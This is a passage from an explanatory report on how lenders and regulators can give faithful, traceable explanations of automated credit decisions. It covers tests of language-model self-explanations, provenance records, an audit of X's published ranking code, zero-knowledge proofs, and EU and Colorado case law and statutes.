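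### Using self-explanations as leads

In *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?*, Teofili, Firmani and colleagues (2026) compared self-explanations directly with post-hoc methods. They asked three language models to decide whether two records described the same thing. Credit-reporting agencies do this when they match accounts to people, and a mistake could put another woman's late payment in the applicant's file.

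The language models scored how much each entry in a record had contributed to their decision and suggested changes that would reverse it. Across ten datasets, these explanations were often unstable and only weakly faithful, and the scores tended to conflict with the suggested changes. Post-hoc methods that reran the model on each altered record were significantly more reliable but required a lot of computation.

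Teofili and colleagues therefore combined the two. They asked for self-explanations in three different ways, collected the highest-ranked entries, and tested those first. This produced explanations about as good as the post-hoc ones with as little as a tenth of the computation. The lender could use the same approach. If the model cites the late payment, the lender has good reason to test it early, but should also test factors the model did not mention.

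### Are the tests unfair to language models?

*From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) argues that existing faithfulness tests do not suit self-explanations. A language model can give different answers to the same prompt, so a changed answer may be due to chance. A missing comma can also change the answer, which makes it hard to say which inputs count as similar. And the model may rely on knowledge from training instead of the text it is given, so removing words from the text may not change its answer.

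These are good reasons to design the tests more carefully, but testing is still useful. Researchers can repeat each run to measure how much answers vary by chance. Mayne and colleagues did this for two models and calculated that perfect explanations could have achieved gains of 78 and 91 percent, whereas the real ones achieved about 35 percent. Chance therefore accounted for less than half of the shortfall. If a comma changes a loan decision, the lender has found a real fault in its system. The lender can add an irrelevant phrase to other copies of the file to see how much any edit affects the result.

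The point about knowledge from training partly supports the tests. Herrewijnen and colleagues accept that it can be evidence of an unfaithful explanation if a model cites certain words but gives the same answer without them. This evidence is not conclusive, because another part of the text might have been enough for the same answer, just as an applicant with two faults might be rejected for either one.

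They suggest treating self-explanations as arguments for a human decision-maker to assess, not as accounts of how the model reached its answer. A loan officer could use the model's paragraph as a reminder to check a late payment it mentions, whether or not that payment influenced the model. But they hold that "an unfaithful explanation cannot be safely acted upon", and that self-explanations are insufficient on their own when a system makes high-stakes decisions without human involvement. Their proposal is therefore useful to an officer who makes the decision himself, but not to an applicant whom the model has already refused.

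### What the lender can truthfully tell the applicant

If the model refused the application and gave a late payment as its reason, the lender has to test that reason before it can truthfully write "We refused you because of your late payment." For example, it could run each version of the applicant's file 20 times, each in a new conversation with the same instructions as in the original decision.

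| Version of her file | Refusals in 20 runs |
|---|---|
| As submitted | 19 |
| No late payment | 18 |
| Card use under 30% | 18 |
| No late payment and card use under 30% | 17 |
| Digital bank statement instead of a scan | 2 |

The model's own explanation was wrong about which factors affected the decision. The lender could write: "A language model refused your application. It would probably have approved the application if you had uploaded a digital bank statement instead of a scan. Your late payment and your card use made little difference." The lender should then correct the fault and decide her case again.

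If the model had refused her original file in only 11 of the 20 runs, chance would have played a large part in the decision. To be truthful, the lender would have to admit in its letter that the same file might have passed on another attempt. No lender would want to admit this, which is a good reason not to let such a system make the decision.

The lender could also include the model's own paragraph, labelled as unverified, software-generated text. That would be honest, but it would give the applicant little help, and she might still believe the paragraph. The lender would still have to give the accurate principal reasons that US credit law requires.

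If a loan officer decided after reading the model's recommendation, the letter should give his reasons and mention the model's part in the decision. He may be mistaken about his own reasons, as people often are. If he simply accepted the recommendation, the lender has to test the model's reasons as if the model had decided alone.

The lender could avoid most of these problems by using the language model only to read documents and fill in the four entries of the points table. The lender could then write: "Software read your documents and recorded one late payment in the past year. Our points table gave you 170 points, and you needed 200." The applicant could check the recorded payment against her own bank statements, and nobody would need the model to generate an explanation for the refusal.

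## Traceability: the record that ties a reason to a decision

Eight months after the lender refuses her, the applicant asks it to check the decision. Her card balance has since changed, and the lender has revised its points table. The refusal letter gave her score as 170 and listed her late payment and use of credit as the reasons. Both reasons may have been true, but nobody can confirm them unless someone kept the old table and balance.

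### What traceability adds to a log

The international engineering standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 12207 defines traceability as the extent to which people can establish how two or more items are related, especially when one comes before another. For a refusal, these items include the letter, the score, the table and the data. *From Traceability to Justifiability* (2026), which quotes the standard, says that organizations approximate traceability with ticket keys, build numbers and consistent identifiers. It also cites a second definition under which each element of a product "establishes its reason for existing". This resembles a justification, but the paper stresses that a traced record contains no assessment of whether the reason is good.

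Kroll's account in *Outlining Traceability* (2021) is broader. It requires records of how a system worked, how people created it and for what purpose, so that someone can explain why it behaves as it does. By this standard, someone must be able to trace the applicant's 35 points for credit use to a row in the table, and also find out which past loans the lender fitted the table to and who decided that the worst range should start at 80 percent.

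*Provenance* is a history of where something came from and what has happened to it since. Singh, Cobbe and Norval (2018), in *Decision Provenance*, apply the idea to whole chains of decisions. They want records of each decision, its inputs and its consequences, so that people can trace the chain forwards as well as backwards. For example, the lender's enquiry may appear in the applicant's credit file, where the next lender's software counts it against her.

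Beaudouin and colleagues describe logging, which is narrower than traceability, as recording a program's actions in a file just before or after they happen. They call a system auditable if someone can evaluate it thoroughly, which generally requires both logs and a way to search them. They say transparency contributes to traceability, whereas in 2019 the European Commission listed traceability as one part of transparency, alongside explainability and communication. Beaudouin and colleagues consider the difference unimportant.

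The difference between traceability and faithfulness matters more. When the lender's network refused the applicant because of her scan, the lender could have logged every input, the network's version, its output and the exact time, and the clerk's letter would still have given her late payment as the reason. An investigator could use the log to expose the mistake, but nothing in it would connect the letter's reasons to the refusal. A reason can also be faithful but untraceable. If an officer refuses someone because of her card balance, truthfully tells her so by phone and writes nothing down, he has no way to prove a year later that this was his reason.

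### The applicant's record

For a refusal under the points table, the lender could keep the following record.

| Item | Entry for the applicant | What nobody could check without it |
|---|---|---|
| Input values, source and time | Balance $4,200, limit $5,000; one late payment to a furniture store, due 14 November 2025; oldest account opened January 2024; no recent applications. All from a credit agency's report of 3 March 2026, 10:14 | Whether the late payment was hers |
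| Feature code | Version 12, which divides balance by limit and gets 84% | Whether the software calculated her credit use correctly |
| Model | Points table, version 7 | Whether 84% earned 35 points |
| Points | 60, 35, 30 and 45, total 170 | Where a later calculation departs from the original |
| Cutoff | 200, in force since 1 January 2026 | Whether 170 was too low on that day |
| Reason-selection method | The two largest shortfalls from the average of all applicants | Why the letter names these two features |
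| Baseline table | Averages of 90, 60, 48 and 42 points | How large each shortfall was |
| Human changes | None | Whether an officer made the decision instead |
| Wording template | Version 4 | Whether the wording matches the feature |
| Notice | Copy of the letter, sent 5 March 2026 | What the lender told her |

The lender can test the record by having someone who had no part in the decision run the stored data through the stored code and tables. The result should be 170 points, a refusal and the same two reasons.

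A failed replay helps locate what is missing from the record. If the lender kept only a link to her current credit file, and she has since paid her card down to $1,200, the replay will use 24 percent as the share of her limit in use, and she will score 205 and pass. If the lender kept everything except the baseline table, and someone substitutes the averages of people just above the cutoff, the score will still be 170. But the reasons will change to her use of credit and her short credit history, and a lender that compares only the scores would not notice the change.

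A successful replay shows that the record is complete, but not that the reasons are true. If a program calculates the score with one table and picks the reasons from another, the replay will reproduce the same letter with the same false reasons. To test a reason, someone has to change the relevant entry and run the file again. Without the late payment, version 7 of the table gives 205 points, which confirms that the payment made the difference. The replay comes first because this test means little if the stored table is not the one used to refuse her.

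European law sets a lower standard. Once the rules for high-risk systems in the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act apply, Article 12 will require these systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime, with traceability suited to their purpose. The Act counts most systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Companies that supply or use high-risk systems will have to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. The article lists what logs must contain only for certain biometric systems. So a lender might log every score but not the baseline table, and an applicant who complained after eight months might find that the log had been deleted.

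### Writing the record so that software can follow it

PROV is the World Wide Web Consortium's standard for describing provenance. It divides a record into *entities* (such as a credit report, a points table or a letter), *activities* (such as scoring an application) and *agents* (the people, organizations or software responsible). A small set of relations connects them.

| Relation in PROV | In the applicant's record |
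|---|---|
| used | The scoring run used her credit report |
| wasGeneratedBy | The scoring run generated the score of 170 |
| wasDerivedFrom | The figure of 84% came from her balance and limit |
| wasAttributedTo | The credit report came from the credit agency |
| wasAssociatedWith | The lender's server carried out the scoring run |
| actedOnBehalfOf | The server acted for the lender |

A program can start at the score and follow these links back to the credit agency. Huynh, Tsakalakis and colleagues (2020), in *Addressing Regulatory Requirements on Explanations for Automated Decisions with Provenance*, used such links to generate explanations. In three months, they built a demonstration with the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator. A model estimated the probability that each fictitious borrower would fail to repay. The system rejected borrowers above 50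 percent, approved those below 20 percent, and sent the rest to a loan officer, whose decisions the researchers simulated.

In one of their examples, a plant operator wants a loan to consolidate debts. The record contains a credit history dated 28 June 2019 and a FICO score dated 30 June. On 3 July the model took six milliseconds to estimate a 35 percent risk and recommended approval. Officer 112 then rejected the application. According to the record, he used the application, the credit history, the FICO score and the model's recommendation, and followed a 2019 loan-review policy.

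To answer an applicant's question, the software runs a query that extracts the relevant part of the record, then fills in a text template. One such question is whether a computer decided alone. The sample answer for a reviewed case is that a credit officer made the decision, based on the application, the automated recommendation, a credit reference and a FICO score. For the plant operator, this answer would be accurate but would not explain why the officer overruled the model, because the record contains who decided, when and with what information, but not the officer's reason.

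Huynh and colleagues identified thirteen kinds of explanation that people might want. Their demonstration produced eight of them, but the model remained a black box. They did not attempt explanations about fairness and bias, because people do not agree on how to define these terms. They also left it to later work to find out whether applicants would accept the explanations.

They also point out that "used" in their records means only that the software passed the data to the model, and the data may have had no effect on the model's output. Provenance is therefore better at ruling reasons out than at confirming them. If the record shows that the applicant's file format never reached the network, directly or through another feature, the scan cannot have caused the network to refuse her. If it did reach the network, someone still has to rerun her file with a digital statement to find out whether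 the format affected the decision.

The loan demonstration led to a longer project called PLEAD. King's College London's *Provenance-based Explanations for Automated Decisions* describes two further examples that PLEAD developed. In one, a company uses data from a credit reference agency to approve or reject a customer's credit card application. In the other, officials in Southampton use a computer to help allocate school places, and dissatisfied parents can appeal. Tsakalakis, Stalla-Bourdillon and colleagues (2022) drew up a taxonomy of explanations for the project, covering the needs of decision-makers, recipients, auditors and regulators.

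PLEAD's method begins at the design stage, when business analysts write down who is involved, why the organization processes the data, and how it currently explains and audits its decisions. Starting there makes sense because the software can only answer questions for which it recorded suitable data. Huynh and colleagues warn that some explanations become impossible if the record lacks the right labels. If a lender doesn't think about baseline tables until a customer complains, it is probably too late to record the data needed to explain that decision.

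### Where the trail breaks

The simplest failure is an overwritten model. Suppose the lender retrains its boosted trees every month and saves each version under the same file name. By the time an applicant complains, the model used to refuse her no longer exists. Retraining on the old data may not reproduce it, since Lin and Wang's 100 models came from the same data but ranked some variables differently. The lender therefore has to keep each model it uses. It can also store the model's *hash*, a short string calculated from the file's contents, in the applicant's record. If anyone alters the file, its hash will almost certainly change, so the stored hash identifies the exact model used.

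Keeping everything is harder if the lender buys its scores from another firm. Singh and colleagues observe that people usually lose sight of data once it crosses a technical or organizational boundary. The lender's record might contain only "score 612, received 3 March". Replaying the decision could show that the lender refuses people with 612 points, but not why the applicant got 612. The lender's contract could require the other firm to send its model version and main reasons with each score, and to keep its own record for as long as the lender does. Singh and colleagues similarly suggest that when organizations share personal data of any kind, each should record when they did so, who sent and received it, on what basis and under what conditions.

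Undocumented human discretion is another gap. If an officer overrides the table, the record should include what he saw, what he changed and the reason he gave at the time. A note written that day is better evidence than his memory a year later, but it can still be a rationalization. The officer's presence in a record also doesn't prove that he did more than click a button. Huynh and colleagues leave open how to tell from provenance whether a person's involvement was meaningful.

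A lender that uses a language model could store the model, the instructions and the file, rerun them, and get an approval where it first got a refusal. It therefore also has to store the model's original output. In the replay test, the steps after that output, such as comparing a score with the cutoff, must give exactly the same result as before. To test the output itself, the lender can only run the file through the model many times and report how often the result is a refusal.

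### An audit of X's published code

A real system can have several of these gaps at once. The social media platform X has published much of the code that chooses posts for its users, first in 2023 and again in a large update in 2025. Bekavac and Mayer (2026) tested how much an outsider could learn from it. The code has about 615,000 lines, so they started from the finished timeline and worked backwards through each step that affected it. They stopped at 13 points where the published code depended on something X had not released.

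They sorted the components into four classes, which apply equally well to a lender.

| Class | What an auditor can see | Example at X | What it would mean at a lender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully inspectable | The rule and its values | A rule that drops posts older than 48 hours | The complete points table |
| Parameter-dependent | The rule, but not the values in use | 30 ranking weights, all set to zero in the released code | A points table with every entry set to zero |
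| Interface only | That the code asks another system for a result | Labels from Grok, X's language model | A score bought from another firm |
| Opaque | Only a name | An internal list of "evergreen" posts | A watch list that the code mentions once |

Bekavac and Mayer traced how X scores a reply by a paying user when it is shown to someone who does not follow that user. An unreleased model predicts 15 kinds of engagement with the reply, and the code combines the predictions into a score using weights that X sets elsewhere. The code then multiplies the score by 0.75 because the viewer does not follow the author, and by 0.75 again because the post is a reply, which leaves about 56 percent of the original score. But these are default values, and X may use others. An auditor can therefore tell that the code has a mechanism for lowering the scores of such replies, but not how much it lowers them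 in practice.

Published code can also mislead people about which rules are active. In 2023, X's code multiplied paying authors' scores by 4 for readers who followed them and by 2 for all other readers. The 2025 code no longer applies these boosts, but it still contains old parts that the current system never calls. Bekavac and Mayer found 36 references to missing values in this leftover code, and say they would have mistaken these for real gaps if they had not checked which code the current system calls. Similarly, a lender might give an auditor three versions of its points table without saying which one it applied to the applicant.

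The code contains filters that can remove posts Grok has labelled as spam, but nothing in the release defines spam. Grok labels each post once and X stores the label, so every later decision about the post uses that same label. But an auditor who ran Grok on the same post might get a different label, even with full access to the model. Bekavac and Mayer conclude that auditors will also need the prompts and the stored outputs.

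Their findings concern the released code, not what X actually runs. They could not observe which settings were active, and they did not analyse a rewritten version X published in January 2026. The audit still shows why publishing a system's code doesn't make its decisions traceable. Tracing a decision also requires the settings in force at the time and the data about that case.

### Genuine quotations that prove little

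Some systems cite evidence for each judgment, which makes their reasons look well documented. Alsayed (2026), in *When AI Should Not Decide*, tested such a system on job interviews, a use of AI that the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act treats as high-risk. A language model wrote answers for imaginary candidates in software engineering, customer support and operations. An AI evaluator judged each answer on three criteria and quoted passages to support its judgments. A separate program checked whether each quotation appeared in the answer.

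In the final test, the evaluator made 648 judgments about 216 answers, and the program confirmed the quotations for 608 of those judgments. It could not verify five, found that one quoted only context, and did not need to check the other 34. A confirmed quotation shows only that the candidate's answer contains those words. Suppose a candidate says, "I restored the database after I had deleted it by mistake", and the evaluator quotes this as proof of careful work. The quotation is genuine, but it supports the opposite conclusion at least as well.

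Checking the quotations made little difference to the results. Without the check, the evaluator made 200 recommendations to advance or reject a candidate, nine of which disagreed with the reference judgments. With the check and its accompanying decision rules, it made 195 recommendations, eight of which disagreed. In an earlier round, recommendations fell from 198 to 192 while disagreements stayed at 26. These figures don't reliably measure how often the evaluator was wrong, because AI also helped produce the reference judgments, but they suggest that false quotations were not the main source of disagreement.

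An auditor can likewise confirm that the "one late payment in the past year" cited in the applicant's letter appears in her credit file. But the auditor needs to establish that the late payment led to the refusal, and the entry alone doesn't show that. The fact cited in the clerk's letter could also be confirmed in the file, even though the real reason was the scan.

### Proving a calculation without revealing the model

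So far the applicant has had to rely on the lender's own record. A dishonest lender could write a convincing one after she complains, with a points table it never used. A *cryptographic commitment* makes this much harder. Before it starts using the table, the lender picks a long random number r, calculates a hash of both together and publishes the result:

c = H(table, r)

Nobody can work out the table from c, and the random number r prevents people from guessing likely tables and comparing their hashes. If the lender later shows an auditor the table and r, the auditor can recalculate c and check whether it matches. The lender can't substitute another table, because finding one that gives the same c is practically impossible. If the lender also committed to its cutoff, reason-selection method and baseline table in this way, it could no longer try several methods and pick the least embarrassing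 reasons.

A commitment still requires the lender to show its table to somebody. A *zero-knowledge proof* avoids this. It is a piece of data that lets a reader verify that a statement is true without learning anything else. In the applicant's case, the statement could be "The lender knows a table and a number r that produce the published value c, and that table gives this file 170 points." The applicant could check the proof by computer without learning the points for any other answer.

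Researchers had already used such proofs to verify the outputs, training, fairness and accuracy of confidential models. *ExpProof* (2025) claims to be the first work to extend them to explanations. It is meant for cases where the company and the customer have conflicting interests, so the customer has good reason to doubt any explanation the company offers. The company commits to its model, then proves that this model produced the decision and that the explanation was calculated correctly.

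The explanation method is LIME, so the proof requires more computation than a proof of the decision alone. If LIME uses 300 altered files, for instance, the proof has to cover the model's output for each one as well as the fitting of the surrogate. *ExpProof* therefore introduces versions of LIME designed to reduce the computation needed for the proof, and shows that the approach is feasible for neural networks and random forests, which combine many decision trees.

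Such a proof does not show that the late payment belongs to the applicant, because it does not check whether her file is correct. It also does not show that the model is fair or accurate, or that an officer followed its output. If a language model makes the decision, the commitment also has to fix the random numbers the model uses. Otherwise the lender could run her file repeatedly and produce a proof only for a run that ended in refusal.

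The proof also doesn't make LIME faithful. When the model had a penalty for having both faults, LIME's estimate wrongly left the applicant just short of the cutoff even without the late payment. The lender could prove that it had calculated the estimate correctly, and she would still wrongly conclude that disputing the payment was pointless. It would be more useful to prove a statement about the model itself, such as "Without the late payment, the committed model gives this file 205 points." That takes only one more run of the model and gives her the fact she needs to decide whether to dispute the payment.

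## The legal right to an explanation and who can check it

A lender has little reason to open its records to a refused applicant unless the law requires it to. In the European Union, the main law is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which governs the use of personal data. Article 22 generally forbids decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. It allows them if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still contest the decision, give her side of the case and demand that a human get involved.

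To contest a decision, a person needs to know what produced it. Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved", and Article 12 requires a company to give it in a "concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible form". Only the preamble mentions an explanation of the decision itself, and scholars disagreed for years about whether the GDPR contained a right to one. Sandra Wachter and others argued in a 2017 article that it did not. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), whose reading of EU law binds national courts, held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that the right exists.

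### A phone contract for 10 euros a month

A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a woman, known in the case as CK, a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria (D&B) had rated her as not creditworthy enough. The Austrian data protection authority ordered D&B to tell her about the logic involved in the assessment. D&B went to court, arguing that because of a trade secret it did not have to disclose more than it already had.

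D&B had told CK that it gave certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting" in calculating her score. In October 2019 the Federal Administrative Court found that she could not understand from this how D&B had arrived at the score, and that D&B had broken the GDPR. The ruling became final, but D&B gave her no further information. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, refused, saying that D&B had already told her enough.

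CK then went to Vienna's administrative court, which noticed that the score D&B had shown her indicated very good credit, while the assessment made for the phone company was that she could not pay 10 euros a month. The account she had received therefore seemed to be false or to describe a different score from the one used against her. In February 2022 the court referred a series of questions to the CJEU (Verwaltungsgericht Wien, 2022). One was whether information is "meaningful" only if the person can use it to tell whether the decision was really based on that information.

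The CJEU paused the case until it had decided C-634/21, which concerned the German credit agency SCHUFA. Credit agencies had argued that they only supply scores and that their customers make the decisions. In December 2023 the Court held that an agency's automated score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. Without that ruling, an agency could have denied making any decision, and the phone company could have said that it did not know how the score worked.

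### What the Court required

The Court began with the word "meaningful". The Dutch and Portuguese versions of the GDPR use words for "useful", the Romanian version uses a word for "relevant", and the English and German words can mean both "easy to understand" and "of some value". The Court treated these meanings as complementary, so the information must be both valuable and easy to understand. For "logic", the Czech and Polish versions use words meaning "procedure" and "principles", and the Court used both in its ruling.

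The table gives the main points by paragraph. The right-hand column covers the case where the applicant's lender is in the EU and its software made the decision alone.

| Paragraph | What the Court held | What it would mean for the applicant |
|---|---|---|
| 58 | She may demand an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data | If the network refused her, the lender must explain the network and not the points table |
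| 59 | Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough | The lender cannot just send her the network's weights |
| 61 | Complexity is no excuse, and she must be able to understand which of her data the company used | The lender cannot reply that nobody understands the network |
| 62 | It may be enough to say how far different data would have changed the result | "Without the late payment, you would have scored 205" might be enough |
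| 65 | If the company showed her one result and used another, it must explain the difference | A lender that shows her 205 points but refused her with 170 must say how it got 170 |
| 74–76 | If the company claims that the information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must give that information to the authority or court, which decides what she sees | The lender cannot withhold its points table just by calling it secret |

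"Actually applied" means the explanation must be faithful, a requirement that closely resembles the US rule that credit notices must describe the factors "actually considered or scored". D&B's "equal weighting" would not meet this requirement if D&B had used another method to produce its assessment for the phone company. The CJEU said that CK could obtain that assessment under her general right to see her data (paragraph 64). D&B would then have to explain how it had reached that result.

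Paragraph 62 is convenient for companies, because a counterfactual is short and reveals little about the model. The Court left it to the Vienna court to decide whether one would be enough for CK. But a single true counterfactual can leave out another factor that mattered. If D&B told CK only that she would have passed had she been ten years older, she might never learn that her address had counted too, and so be unable to object to being judged by her neighbourhood. Because the paragraph refers to the data "taken into account", a careful court could require D&B to mention both age and address.

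### The expert's longer list

The Vienna court had asked an expert what CK would need. He or she thought that D&B should disclose at least:

- the personal data it had used, such as her date of birth, address and sex;
- the mathematical formula behind the score;
- the value it had given her for each factor;
- the exact ranges within which different data receive the same value.

The applicant could use this list to redo the lender's sum and get 170 points. But she would get 170 whether or not the lender used the table to refuse her. If the network refused her because of her scan, she could check every figure on the list and find nothing wrong.

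The expert therefore also wanted D&B to hand over other people's scores, calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's score. According to the Advocate General, who advises the Court before it rules, the expert asked for at least 25 comparable cases that were not anonymised. The Vienna court thought CK could verify D&B's account only with all of this information.

Comparison cases would give the applicant a real test. If she had the files and outcomes of 25 other applicants, she could score each with the table and look for decisions that do not fit, such as a refusal at 205 points. Suppose the network departs from the table in a share p of all decisions. If someone chose the cases at random, her chance of seeing at least one departure would be

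1 − (1 − p)²⁵

The chance that 25 cases include at least one departure from the table is about 93 percent if the network departs from it in one case out of ten, but only 22 percent if it does so in one out of a hundred. A lender that chose the cases itself could leave out the departures. Even if she found one, it would show her only that the table was incomplete, unless the files also recorded who had uploaded a scan. The check would also disclose the finances of 25 strangers to her.

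Advocate General Richard de la Tour (2024) rejected much of the list in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. He argued that companies need not disclose algorithms that a person without technical expertise could not understand, and that they generally need not give her other people's personal data, though anonymised examples might help her. But he also said she must be able to check that there is an "objectively verifiable consistency and causal link" between the stated method and the result.

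The Court agreed with him about algorithms but did not repeat that requirement. It answered the question about checking the explanation together with two others, describing what the company must explain without saying whether CK must be able to test it. It did discuss her right to check her personal data, but placed that right in a different part of Article 15 (paragraph 63). Under the judgment, a false explanation is unlawful because it does not describe what the company "actually applied", but CK has no specific way to find out that it is false.

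### A short account for her and a full one for a checker

CK found out because D&B's account contradicted the refusal. Most false explanations are harder to spot. In the letter, the clerk blamed the applicant's late payment and card use. That explanation fitted both the applicant's file and the refusal, so she would have had no reason to complain.

A common answer is to disclose in layers, giving the person affected a few sentences and a regulator or court the data, the model and the records. The GDPR already provides the means for this, because a data protection authority can demand all the information it needs for its work and its staff are bound to secrecy. An applicant can then benefit from someone else checking the formula without having to understand it, and the lender can keep its model from competitors.

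This largely resolves the conflict between a short explanation and a complete one. Whether it catches false explanations depends on what the checker does. The duty in paragraphs 74 to 76 arises when a company claims that information is protected. The authority must then weigh the two sides' interests and decide how much the person may see. The Vienna court had also asked whether the authority should verify that the company's information was accurate, but the CJEU mentioned only the weighing in its answer. An authority may investigate accuracy under its general powers, but it could carry out the task set by the judgment without doing so.

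An official can also check an explanation against the wrong thing. According to D&B, the score it showed CK came from equal weighting. An official who checked the explanation against that score might have found that they matched, but the official would have had to check it against the assessment that led to the refusal. In the applicant's case, an official who received only the points table would calculate 170 points and approve the clerk's letter. The official needs access to the system that made the decision in order to test the letter's reasons on it.

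The Vienna court also worried, Richard de la Tour reports, that the person may be unable to check or challenge anything herself if only the authority sees the details. The EU's trade secrets directive offers a possible compromise. In lawsuits over stolen secrets, a judge can restrict documents to a small group of people, which must include at least one person from each side and their lawyers. An expert chosen by CK could similarly examine D&B's formula under a duty of confidentiality and tell her whether the explanation was true.

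None of this happens unless somebody starts an inquiry. An authority that waits for complaints will mostly hear from people like CK, whose explanations were obviously wrong. It could instead pick explanation letters at random and test each stated reason on the original system. If 5 percent of a lender's letters were false, a random sample of 60 would contain at least one false letter about 95 percent of the time. With such checks, the short account is enough for the applicant, because she does not have to detect false reasons herself.

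### European enforcement since the judgment

After the CJEU's ruling, CK's case went back to the administrative court in Vienna, which has to decide exactly what D&B must tell her. That court does not seem to have published a decision since.

Within two weeks, the Austrian data protection authority told the credit agencies' trade body in a circular that it would now apply a high standard (Datenschutzbehörde, 2025). A general description of how scoring works would probably not be enough, and an explanation had to address the individual's own case. Companies that claimed trade secrecy would have to show the material to the authority, and the authority could fine any company that failed to explain or cooperate.

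It applied this standard in September 2025 to KSV1870, an Austrian credit agency. A man had used an agent to arrange his electricity and gas. The energy supplier welcomed him as a customer and then, within a minute, rejected him because of his credit. According to his complaint, KSV1870 had given him a risk score of 403. A later letter from the supplier suggested that it automatically refused anyone with a score of 400 or more. After he objected, KSV1870 checked his score by hand and improved it, but by then he had signed a more expensive contract elsewhere.

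When a man asked the agency KSV1870 how his score worked, it sent him a list of variables and said that each could have a positive, negative or neutral effect. The Datenschutzbehörde (2025) called this trivial, since no other kind of effect is conceivable. The agency also said that missed payments count against people and that owning property counts in their favour, which the authority thought any layperson would know. These statements may all have been true, but he could not use them to judge whether his data were correct or to see how far different data would have changed the result. His score was 403 and the limit was 400, so a small correction might have changed the outcome.

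The authority gave KSV1870 four weeks to tell him which of his data it had used, which mathematical and statistical principles it had used to calculate the score, how each input had affected the result, and what the score could mean for his contracts. An average person had to be able to understand the answer. The authority also criticised the agency for contradicting itself about where his data came from and which data it had passed to the supplier, because this left him unable to trace the decision. The order does not require KSV1870 to supply comparison cases or any other way to test its account.

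The authority accepted that an automated decision was necessary for the supplier's contract, but the supplier still had to explain it. The supplier received at least 6,000 applications a month, and checking them by hand at half an hour each would take 3,000 hours a month, the work of about 18 full-time employees. KSV1870 had neither a contract with the man nor his consent, and the authority banned it from calculating scores about him for automated decisions unless he agreed. KSV1870 could appeal, which would normally suspend the order. The Datenschutzbehörde's annual report lists a further decision on the duty to explain, dated 14 October 2025.

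Hamburg's data protection authority issued a decision in 2025 that applied the SCHUFA ruling to the financial sector, according to datenschutz notizen, a German data protection blog.

Later rulings have concerned who can claim the right. In one Austrian case, a mail-order company had looked up a man's credit score in 2019. Such companies use scores to decide whether a customer may pay by invoice or in instalments, and a poor score can lead to an automatic refusal. A lower court held that he was entitled to an explanation because the score was a decisive factor for companies that bought it. In June 2026 the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), Austria's highest administrative court, overturned that judgment. It held that the possibility of a decision was not enough, and that the lower court had not established that anyone had made one about him.

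*Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (2025), a judgment of the regional court in Bayreuth, Germany, is more helpful to customers because it presumes that a company which pays for scores relies heavily on them, unless someone shows otherwise. The two rulings do not necessarily conflict, because the German presumption is about how much a decision depended on a score, while the Austrian court wanted proof that there had been a decision. The presumption would help a loan applicant who knows that her lender refused her but cannot easily find out how much weight it gave to a score it had bought. It would help her less if an online shop had left "pay by invoice" off her screen without telling her, since she might never realise that anyone had made a decision.

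The Austrian court has also made it harder for companies to end a case with a late and partial answer. In December 2025, it refused to treat a dispute as over merely because the company had since supplied more information (Verwaltungsgerichtshof, 2025). The authority had given reasons to think the new explanation was still incomplete, and the court could not dismiss them without examining what the GDPR requires. The CJEU may have to return to the subject, since *Vorabentscheidungsersuchen zum automatischen Scoring (Kreditwürdigkeitsprüfung)* (Kellner and Legath, 2025) reports a new request for a ruling on automated credit scoring under Article 22.

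Article 22 may change, because the European Commission proposed rewording it in November 2025 as part of a package on data rules. All the rulings described here apply the earlier wording.

### The AI Act and Colorado

Article 86 of the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act also gives people the right to ask whoever uses a high-risk system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements, according to Agent Liability EU's unofficial guide, *EU AI Act Article 86*. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects. Because the article covers the system's role in a decision, it can also help someone whose loan officer made the decision with a system's advice. The GDPR right is less certain to apply in that case, because it requires a solely automated decision or a score that largely determined the outcome.

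It is unclear how far people can rely on Article 86 at present. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* shows that the EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems, and those for credit scoring now start in December 2027. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* explains that the delay covers Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so on a literal reading people have been able to use it since 2 August 2026, when the provisions that the EU did not postpone began to apply. But the postponed part includes Article 6, which determines which systems are high-risk, and Article 13, which requires a system's supplier to give its users the information they need to explain a decision. A lender could therefore argue that no system is legally high-risk until December 2027, and even a lender willing to explain a decision might not yet have the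 information to do so.

Colorado passed the first comprehensive AI law of any US state in 2024 but replaced it before it took effect. The governor signed the new law, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026. It applies to automated tools that "materially influence" important decisions about consumers (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026), and takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it. Morrison Foerster (2026) describe it as a lighter-touch regime. It drops the earlier law's duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination (DLA Piper, *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation*, 2026).

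The remaining duties mostly concern individual decisions. Particle's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law and Replaces 2024 Rules* gives the fullest account of them, but Particle is a news aggregator, so the details need checking against the statute. The article lists advance notice, a plain-language explanation, a right to correct data, meaningful human review, and records kept for three years. The AI Act's minimum for logs is only six months.

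| Law | Wording that bears on faithfulness | Wording that bears on intelligibility | Position in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, as the CJEU reads it | The procedure and principles "actually applied" | "concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible form" | In force |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The system's role and the decision's main elements | "clear and meaningful explanations" | Disputable until December 2027 |
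| Colorado, SB 26-189 | Correction of data, human review and records | A plain-language explanation | Due to start on 1 January 2027 |

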